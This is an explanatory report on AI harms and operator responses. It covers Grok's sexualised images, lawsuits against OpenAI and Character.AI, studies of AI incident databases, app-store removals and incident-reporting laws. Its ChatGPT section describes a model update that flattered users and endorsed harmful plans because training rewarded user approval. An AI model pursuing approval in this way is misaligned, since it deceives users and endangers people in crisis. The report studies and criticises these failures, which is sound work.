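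Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, is suing xAI for invasion of privacy over sexualised images of her (ABC News, *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026). She has asked the High Court to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). She also wants xAI to delete the images (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026).

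Victims may struggle to get images deleted without going to court. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported intimate images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright infringement.

The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate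 product.

On 2 December the EU also began to ban AI nudification apps under a different law, the AI Act. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too, according to a July 2026 National Law Review article. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new American law did not reduce activity on three forums where people make such images, which gives her doubts some support. A large company may respond differently, because regulators can find and fine it much more easily than anonymous forum members.

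## ChatGPT, Character.AI and users in crisis

A chatbot can harm its own user, for example by agreeing with someone who is suicidal or delusional, whereas Grok's sexualised images mostly harmed people other than the user who asked for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. Families and at least ten American states have since sued the company over suicides and other harm. Character.AI, a smaller company that lets people chat with invented characters, faced similar lawsuits, barred minors from open-ended chat and later went bankrupt.

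### The update that flattered users

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. The model may flatter users or agree with a false belief or a dangerous plan.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It also praised a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI edited the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

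OpenAI traces the fault to preference training, in which it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An invented example shows how this can change what the model learns. Suppose the total reward is (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating, where w is the weight on users' ratings:

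| | Main score | User rating | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With a low weight on ratings, training favours the honest answer. With a higher one it favours flattery, although neither answer has changed.

OpenAI did not publish its real weights. It called this explanation an early assessment and thought that other changes in the update may have contributed, including one to how ChatGPT uses its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

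OpenAI's checks before launch failed for several reasons. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users rather than people in a mental health crisis. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. The company later described that decision as "the wrong call".

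The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. A trial of this kind is also unlikely to reveal harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be about 15 people in a trial of 10,000. Even if the model treated all of them badly, they would be too few to affect the average rating much, and some of them might still have given it a thumbs-up.

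OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first report on the incident, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and system prompts. The rollback removed the sudden deterioration but may not have removed the underlying tendency, since OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

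### Why agreement is dangerous in a crisis

Too much praise from a chatbot does most people little harm. But someone with severe depression may believe that their family would be better off without them, and a model that has learned to please may respond as if this were a reasonable opinion, where a friend would dispute it. If a person with delusions asks how to find the microphones they believe their neighbours have hidden, even a polite, practical answer confirms the delusion. Experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* warn that chatbots can encourage emotional dependence and reinforce harmful thinking, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems.

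Blunt disagreement isn't a good solution either, because a person who feels judged may stop talking. A good reply takes the person's distress seriously without accepting their conclusion, and encourages them to contact someone who can help. Training a model to respond this way is harder than training it to refuse, because it has to do so in every reply of the conversation.

ChatGPT has had particular trouble with long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the model can eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards. One likely reason is that the model's earlier replies influence the next one, as they did in Grok's threads, so a hundred replies that go along with a user's despair make another more probable.

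Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a 0.5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, a user who received five replies would have about a 2.5% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, and a user who received 200 would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

Separate filters can miss a crisis too. OpenAI found that its classifier sometimes failed to block content because it rated the content as less serious than it was. Signs of risk may also be spread over several conversations, or over many messages that are not alarming individually. OpenAI later developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risk that builds up over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, so this safeguard seems to have little downside for ordinary users.

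### The Raine case and the problem of proving cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother, helped him plan his death and offered to draft a note. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so if the allegations are true, the fault was in a version OpenAI considered normal.

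OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

The referrals are relevant, but they don't refute the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give harmful answers afterwards. The argument about the terms of use is weaker. The safeguards are meant to protect users such as teenagers in crisis, and OpenAI should expect some of these users to try to get past them.

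Cause is the hardest thing to prove in such a case. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, a group of 800 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. That someone used ChatGPT before they died is therefore no evidence that it contributed. The transcripts are much better evidence, since they show what the chatbot wrote and how the person replied. But they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and they leave out people whom ChatGPT may have persuaded to get help.

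Other private suits allege different harms. In March 2026 a 49-year-old woman from Pennsylvania sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that prolonged use of ChatGPT had caused her severe psychiatric harm (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). Another family alleges that the chatbot told their teenage son it was safe to combine certain drugs, and that he died as a result. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

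### Ten states sue OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The state cites Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued the company in September.

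On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced its suit in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models.

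The attorneys general sued separately to use their own states' consumer protection laws (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills had not had a committee vote. These laws also give the states an easier case to prove than a bereaved family has, because a state can show that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

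Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI for $2.035 billion in Multnomah County Circuit Court (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). The state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit (OPB, 2026, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*). Oregon alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to a child's use of ChatGPT, and that its newest protections for teenagers are easy to get around.

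OpenAI told the states in reply that no system can be perfect, that it has built protections for young users that many rival products lack, and that any new rules should apply to the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the October suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The timing could matter if a court considers ordering further changes, but it would not excuse earlier misleading statements.

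As of early December, no court had ruled on whether the allegations in the October and November suits were true. The suits may never reach a verdict. In August 2026, Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to add child-safety measures.

### What OpenAI changed

Besides the rollback, OpenAI has made at least six changes that affect users in crisis:

| Date | Change | Evidence of its effect |
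|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models | OpenAI says these models apply its safety rules more consistently |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts to parents in some high-risk situations | Testers in 2026 got no alerts on new accounts |
| 3 October 2025 | Retrained the default model to recognise and respond to distress | OpenAI reports 65% to 80% fewer bad replies |
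| January 2026 | Age prediction, meant to give minors a restricted version automatically | Testers' adult accounts never switched, even when they said they were 13 |
| February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI has not reported whether this reduced harm |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for ages 13 to 17 | Testers found that ChatGPT still missed over a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made |

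Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the first of these. It also reported that more than 90 doctors in 30 countries would advise on mental health and help evaluate the models.

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that a similar share were unusually attached to ChatGPT and that hundreds of thousands showed signs of psychosis or mania.

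OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. If 0.1% of users had suicidal plans, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 0.14% of all users, and more than a third of those flags would be wrong. The estimates are good enough to show that the problem is large, but not whether it is growing.

More data has been published on the retrained model than on any other change. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm a conversation and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) gives the date of the update and the overall reduction in bad replies.

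The size of the improvement depends on the test. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations, the share of replies about suicide that followed its guidelines rose from 77% to 91%, The Decoder reports. Failures therefore fell by about 61%. For psychosis and mania, the share following the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o, independent clinicians counted 52% fewer problematic answers about suicide and self-harm, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*.

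These gains are substantial, and the clinicians' review makes them more credible. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that, as with the company's other safety tests, the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The real failure rate is probably much lower than 9%. If it were 1%, and each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, ChatGPT would still fail 12,000 of them each week.

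### Independent tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The institute gets some of its money from the AI industry, including makers of products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

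After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made across several mental health conditions. It also fell short of the institute's 95% standard on three of the five kinds of severe harm that the institute treats as most important. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others had worsened since the summer.

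OpenAI may have made other changes to ChatGPT between the two rounds of tests, so the new teen features may not have caused the decline. The failures after the launch are stronger evidence because they don't depend on comparing the two rounds. They don't contradict OpenAI's 91% figure for replies about suicide, since the two organisations used different prompts and standards, nearly a year apart.

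The parental alerts did particularly badly. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because a false alarm could expose a private conversation and make a teenager less willing to ask for help. But a parent who switched on the alerts may take silence to mean nothing is wrong. Oregon's lawsuit makes the same complaint about the alerts, though the state may have relied on these tests.

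The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer a safe version. This would be a large restriction, since 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds in the institute's survey mentioned using ChatGPT, and many presumably use it for harmless purposes such as homework. A ban would also depend on age prediction, which failed in the same tests. Some teenagers would claim to be adults and lose the protections that work.

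### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after telling users that only 0.1% of them still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this share could have meant hundreds of thousands of people. Some users campaigned to keep the model.

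Their objection deserves some weight. Most of them were presumably not in crisis, and adults can reasonably prefer a warmer chatbot. Suddenly removing a model can also hurt people who depend on it, including vulnerable people. But the qualities these users missed may be hard to separate from the agreeableness that made the model dangerous to others. A user's affection for a chatbot is also poor evidence that it is good for them. OpenAI had made the mistake of relying on such evidence in April 2025, when it trusted the users who liked the sycophantic update.

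The protest also shows how users can pressure a company to keep a harmful feature. Users who feel attached to a model can complain and cancel their subscriptions, while those it has harmed may not recognise the harm or may be unable to report it.

### Character.AI bars minors and goes bankrupt

Emotional attachment was a much larger part of Character.AI's business. Its users chat with characters, many made by other users, that can act as friends or romantic partners. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of these characters. Other families sued later. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

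Character.AI first added safeguards for teenagers, as OpenAI did, but by 25 November 2025 it had also stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. They could still use other features, such as making videos. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the families' suits, including Garcia's. They did not disclose the terms.

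A ban on open-ended chat prevents more harm than a filter because it stops teenagers from getting any reply from a character, whereas a filter has to recognise each crisis. The ban doesn't protect vulnerable adults, though, or minors whom the company can't identify. It was also a more drastic step for Character.AI than it would be for OpenAI, since conversation with characters was Character.AI's main product.

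Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month. The lawsuits and the loss of young users may have contributed, but it is unclear how much. When the company tried to sell its business, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, which a court must still approve.

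When it announced the auction result, Character.AI said that the service will keep running and that users' data will pass to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of those under 18. Adults who confided in a character will therefore have their conversations passed to a company they did not choose. A buyer in this kind of bankruptcy sale can usually acquire a business without its old debts, so any families who have not yet settled may have to compete with other creditors for what is left of the original company.

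## How operators respond across thousands of recorded incidents

Few operators lose their business over a harmful system, as Character.AI did. Most issue a statement, and fewer change the system or withdraw it. The table below compares ten systems. Where outsiders found the fault, the time to first response is measured from when the fault became public.

| System | Cause | Who found the fault | First response | Kind of response | Did the harm recur? |
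|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Too few dark-skinned people in the training data, by Google's account | A user | Within 90 minutes | Apology, then a blocked label | Not reported for that label |
| COMPAS, 2016 | Partly different arrest rates, partly inputs that outsiders can't check | Journalists | Within weeks | Denial of bias | Probably, since courts still use it |
| Amazon's hiring tool, 2015 | Past résumés that came mostly from men | Amazon | Not public | Edited terms, then withdrawal | Not after withdrawal |
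| Smart Check, 2022–23 | Probably proxies in records of past investigations | The city of Amsterdam | Before live use | Retraining, then withdrawal | Yes, against other groups, until withdrawal |
| Tay, 2016 | A repeat function, and perhaps learning from users | Twitter users | Within 16 hours | Deleted posts, withdrawal, apology | Not after withdrawal |
| Dialect bias in language models, 2024 | Web text, and later training that overlooks dialect | Academic researchers | None reported | None reported | Yes, in models tested in 2026 |
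| Gemini's images, 2024 | Tuning for variety that ignored context | Users | Within days | Apology, temporary withdrawal, new model | Not reported |
| Grok's hateful posts, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by a code update, by xAI's account | X users | Within a day | Deleted posts, paused replies, changed instructions | Yes, in March 2026 |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Image editing with weak limits and automatic publication | X users and the people shown | Days after requests surged | Restricted access, then a partial block | Yes, in February and March 2026 |
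| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Probably a training reward based on users' ratings | Users | About three days | Changed instructions, then a rollback | Not in that form, but later tests found other failures with users in crisis |

Outsiders found the fault in eight of the ten systems. Operators may find more than a fifth of their own faults, because the ones they find and quietly fix rarely become known. Amazon and Amsterdam are unusual in that the public learned what their internal tests had found.

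Companies responded fastest when anyone with an account could reproduce the fault and post a screenshot. Defendants scored by COMPAS could not run the software, and reporters needed thousands of court records to measure the racial gap in its error rates.

Withdrawing a system was the most reliable way to stop the harm. Restoring an earlier version also stopped ChatGPT's sudden flattery, because OpenAI could undo a recent update. Grok's operator kept the chatbot in service while changing its instructions and adding filters, and users found other ways to get harmful output. None of the ten operators is known to have compensated the people these systems harmed, although the Dutch state paid victims of the childcare benefits scandal.

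Ten well-known cases can't show what operators usually do, so researchers have also studied much larger collections of incidents.

### Statements, fixes and payments

Xiao and colleagues studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents maintained by volunteers. They read the entries and identified 671 in which someone had responded substantially, such as by paying a refund, redesigning a product or opening an investigation that had consequences. They drew up a list of ten kinds of response from a random sample of 200 of these, then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to check every incident for each kind.

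| Response | Incidents | Share | Most often taken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Punishment, such as a fine or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments (101) |
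| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | The general public (70) |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

An incident can appear in several rows. The 51% figure for statements includes denials and excuses as well as apologies, so it does not measure how often someone admitted fault. Xiao and colleagues report that 15% of incidents led to some form of remedy, but that figure combines compensation with punishment.

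They conclude that companies are more likely to manage how the public sees an incident than to correct its cause. The figures partly support this, since AI companies made statements more than four times as often as they changed a system's design. But a statement takes little effort and is easy for a reporter to find, while a redesign may take months and go unannounced.

The low figure for discontinuation, 4%, is also hard to judge because the database includes incidents in which an individual misused a widely available tool, for example to make fake nude pictures of someone. Shutting down the tool might be right in some of these cases but excessive in others, so the 4% is not the share of seriously faulty systems that operators withdrew.

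To check the language model, three people labelled 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response. The model identified the response correctly 87% of the time and who made it 79% of the time. That is good enough to show the broad pattern, but small errors can distort the counts of rare responses. Suppose 42 of the 1,060 incidents really ended in discontinuation, and the model found all of them but also wrongly flagged 2% of the others. The count would be 62, almost 50% too high.

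### Denial and delayed correction

Popchanovska and colleagues used a larger collection of 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They used one news article to represent each entry. The language model GPT-5-mini listed the responses reported in the article, then assigned up to five labels from a list of 32. The list extends an earlier one from MIT, which covered planned safety measures but not lawsuits, compensation or denial.

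The model found no response in 2,803 entries, or 29%. This share ranged from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 35% in the OECD monitor. Such a large gap is more likely due to differences in how the databases select incidents and articles than to a real difference in how operators behaved. A formatting error removed another nine entries, which left 6,893 for the analysis.

Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of these entries, depending on the database. Investigations into the incident appeared in 30% to 43%, and restrictions on the system or its use in 20% to 25%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, because they exclude entries with no reported response and count temporary pauses as well as permanent discontinuation as restrictions.

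Assigning the labels involves a lot of judgement. When two people independently labelled 300 entries, they agreed on 66% of all the labels that either had used. The model's agreement was higher, at 76% with one person and 81% with the other. But both the people and the model worked from the category names without seeing the definitions, so this agreement doesn't prove that the labels match what the researchers meant.

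Avoidance and denial appeared in 288 entries, about 4%. Popchanovska and colleagues think this is an underestimate, because articles seldom report that a company said nothing. Some of the 288 are also doubtful examples, such as an executive's reply to a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

Timothy Coombs's Situational Crisis Communication Theory sorts a company's replies into denying a problem, diminishing it and rebuilding trust. According to the theory, the choice depends on how much responsibility the public assigns to the company. A company can use more than one strategy at once. For example, Air Canada promised to update a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about a refund, but refused to pay him, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

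The theory concerns a company's reputation, so Popchanovska and colleagues use a model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to explain how denial could affect safety. In this model, regulators set limits on companies, managers set limits on their staff, and staff set limits on the technology. Each level needs information from the one below to know whether its limits are working. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or not enforced, or when that information is missing, wrong or late. A company that denies a fault can therefore delay the order or redesign that would correct it.

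This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether faults lasted longer after a denial. One of their examples shows that denial does not always cause delay. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details in 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI maintained that it complied with European data protection law, but still blocked ChatGPT in Italy and fixed several of the violations before resuming the service. The regulator already knew about the breach, so the company's denial could not keep it from acting. Denial is probably more harmful when only the operator has the evidence. The British police's face searches suggest that silence can have the same effect, since the regulator there discovered the bias in them late.

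### Why organisations abandon an algorithm

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that organisations had abandoned the algorithm in 24 cases. This 60% is not comparable with the 4% of incidents that led to discontinuation, because the study looked for systems that critics wanted to end and chose cases with plenty of public documents. It also counted a product as abandoned even if only one customer had stopped using it.

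Organisations chose to end most of the 24 themselves. A typical campaign began when people discovered the system or the harm it did. They gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the organisation, which then decided whether to repair the system, keep it or drop it. These stages often overlapped or repeated.

Operators withdrew consumer products faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. Companies could also give up a chatbot more easily than an agency could give up software it depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much home care disabled people received, officials had to quickly find another way to assess those people. This may help explain why Microsoft could withdraw Tay within a day while courts kept using COMPAS.

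Publicity often affected how operators responded. Oregon's child welfare agency decided to stop using a screening algorithm two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the project had been running for four years. Critics also had more success when they could test a system themselves. Those without access sometimes collected their own data. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the care of 1,200 patients.

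Lawsuits could force an unwilling organisation to act, but they took years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Johnson and colleagues found that new laws banning a particular use worked much faster, though they need enough political support to pass.

These findings come from a close reading of 40 selected cases, so they can't establish how much each factor matters. News coverage may lead organisations to drop an algorithm sooner, but reporters may also choose the worst systems, which organisations would have dropped anyway. Most of the public records also omit private reasons, such as cost or pressure from shareholders.

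Abandoning an algorithm often did little for the people it had already harmed. Most organisations did not reconsider its past decisions. British exam boards were an exception, replacing all the grades an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid a $460,000 settlement to three people whose care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. The algorithm's outside developer paid none of the settlement.

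A product can also stay on the market after a customer drops it. Several American cities stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen, but its maker kept selling it to others and changed the company's name. A developer that loses one customer has little reason to fix a system that others still buy.

### What incident databases miss

Databases built from news reports miss faults that operators fix quietly and faults that nobody notices, so the share of faults they record as fixed can be far from the true share. Suppose 1,000 systems develop a fault, 50 of them reach the news, and operators fix 20 of those 50. The database would show that operators fixed 40%, whether they had also quietly fixed 700 of the other systems, making the true share 72%, or only 100, making it 12%.

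Lawsuits and fines also get more news coverage than retraining a model, because they make better stories and retraining usually happens in private. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their figures probably overstate legal and financial responses relative to technical ones.

The researchers also used only the first article linked in each database entry, and early reports can't describe what happened later. A story from Tay's first day might mention deleted posts but not that Microsoft never brought the chatbot back. The databases also overlap, and the researchers did not remove duplicates.

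Even an accurate report may describe only what an operator promised to do, and the labels do not separate promises from actions. In one entry, they even covered general advice to readers about avoiding scams. The technology news site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors appeared in many of them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. An entry based on the January announcement would make the response look more lasting than it was.

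Neither large study measured whether the responses worked. When researchers can't retest a system, they could at least follow the incident for a year or two and record whether the same harm happened again.

### Removal by app stores and retailers

Companies that distribute an AI product can act when its operator does not. In November 2026, Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie from its App Store worldwide, citing sexual content. Talkie, which belongs to the Chinese company MiniMax, lets users talk to invented characters, often in a romantic tone. According to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), Apple acted after journalists from ABC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked it for comment. Parents in Australia and the United States had told the journalists about sexual and abusive conversations between their children and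 the characters.

*Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) reports that Talkie was rated 18+ but relied on users to state their own age. It estimates that the app had 11 million monthly users, and reports that Talkie and its Chinese version brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024. MiniMax therefore had a strong financial reason to keep the app running, whereas Apple could remove it at little cost.

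Talkie kept operating after Apple removed it from the App Store. Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026) points out that copies already on iPhones still worked. The app was also still on Google Play when the investigation came out. Days after Apple's removal, Talkie itself blocked people in Australia and the UK from using its website, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). The timing suggests that the publicity or Apple's decision had some influence, but the company may also have feared regulators in those countries.

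Amazon took similar action against children's toys with built-in chatbots. The consumer group PIRG had found for the second year in a row that such toys would discuss sexual topics and explain how to light a match or find kitchen knives. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC News got a plush cat to describe rape and executions in graphic detail. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling these toys. By 2 December, Amazon had removed most of them, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, but eBay had not followed.

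To sell AI toys on Amazon, brands must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that a few toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how the approval process would work. A law could set a clearer rule for every shop. California will soon ban sales of these toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

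A retailer can act much faster than a court because it only has to apply its own rules. But both removals followed tests or investigations by outsiders, so a dangerous product that nobody has examined may stay on sale. Removal also protects new customers better than existing ones. And it can't help people whom courts, employers or welfare offices score with software, since the software doesn't reach them through an app store or retailer.

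### Duties to report serious incidents

Some new laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, so that regulators need not depend on journalists to discover them. The main duties in the European Union, California and New York start at different times:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline for a report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
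| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the system's provider | Usually 15 days, or 10 after a death | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

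The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, welfare and policing as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. A serious incident under the Act can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A welfare model that unlawfully discriminated by nationality could therefore qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

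California's definition is much narrower. It covers events such as a catastrophe caused by a model, or a developer losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. A biased risk score, a racist post or a fake nude picture would not normally count. Even a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot probably would not, unless it met one of these conditions.

A separate California law on companion chatbots addresses part of that gap by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports could show whether a company makes many referrals or almost none, but not how many it should have made. The testers of ChatGPT for Teens could identify missed referrals only because they had written the conversations themselves.

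Reporting an incident to a regulator does not necessarily inform the public. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Secrecy may make companies more willing to report, and publishing some details could help attackers. But researchers could not match a summary to a particular system to test whether the operator had fixed it.
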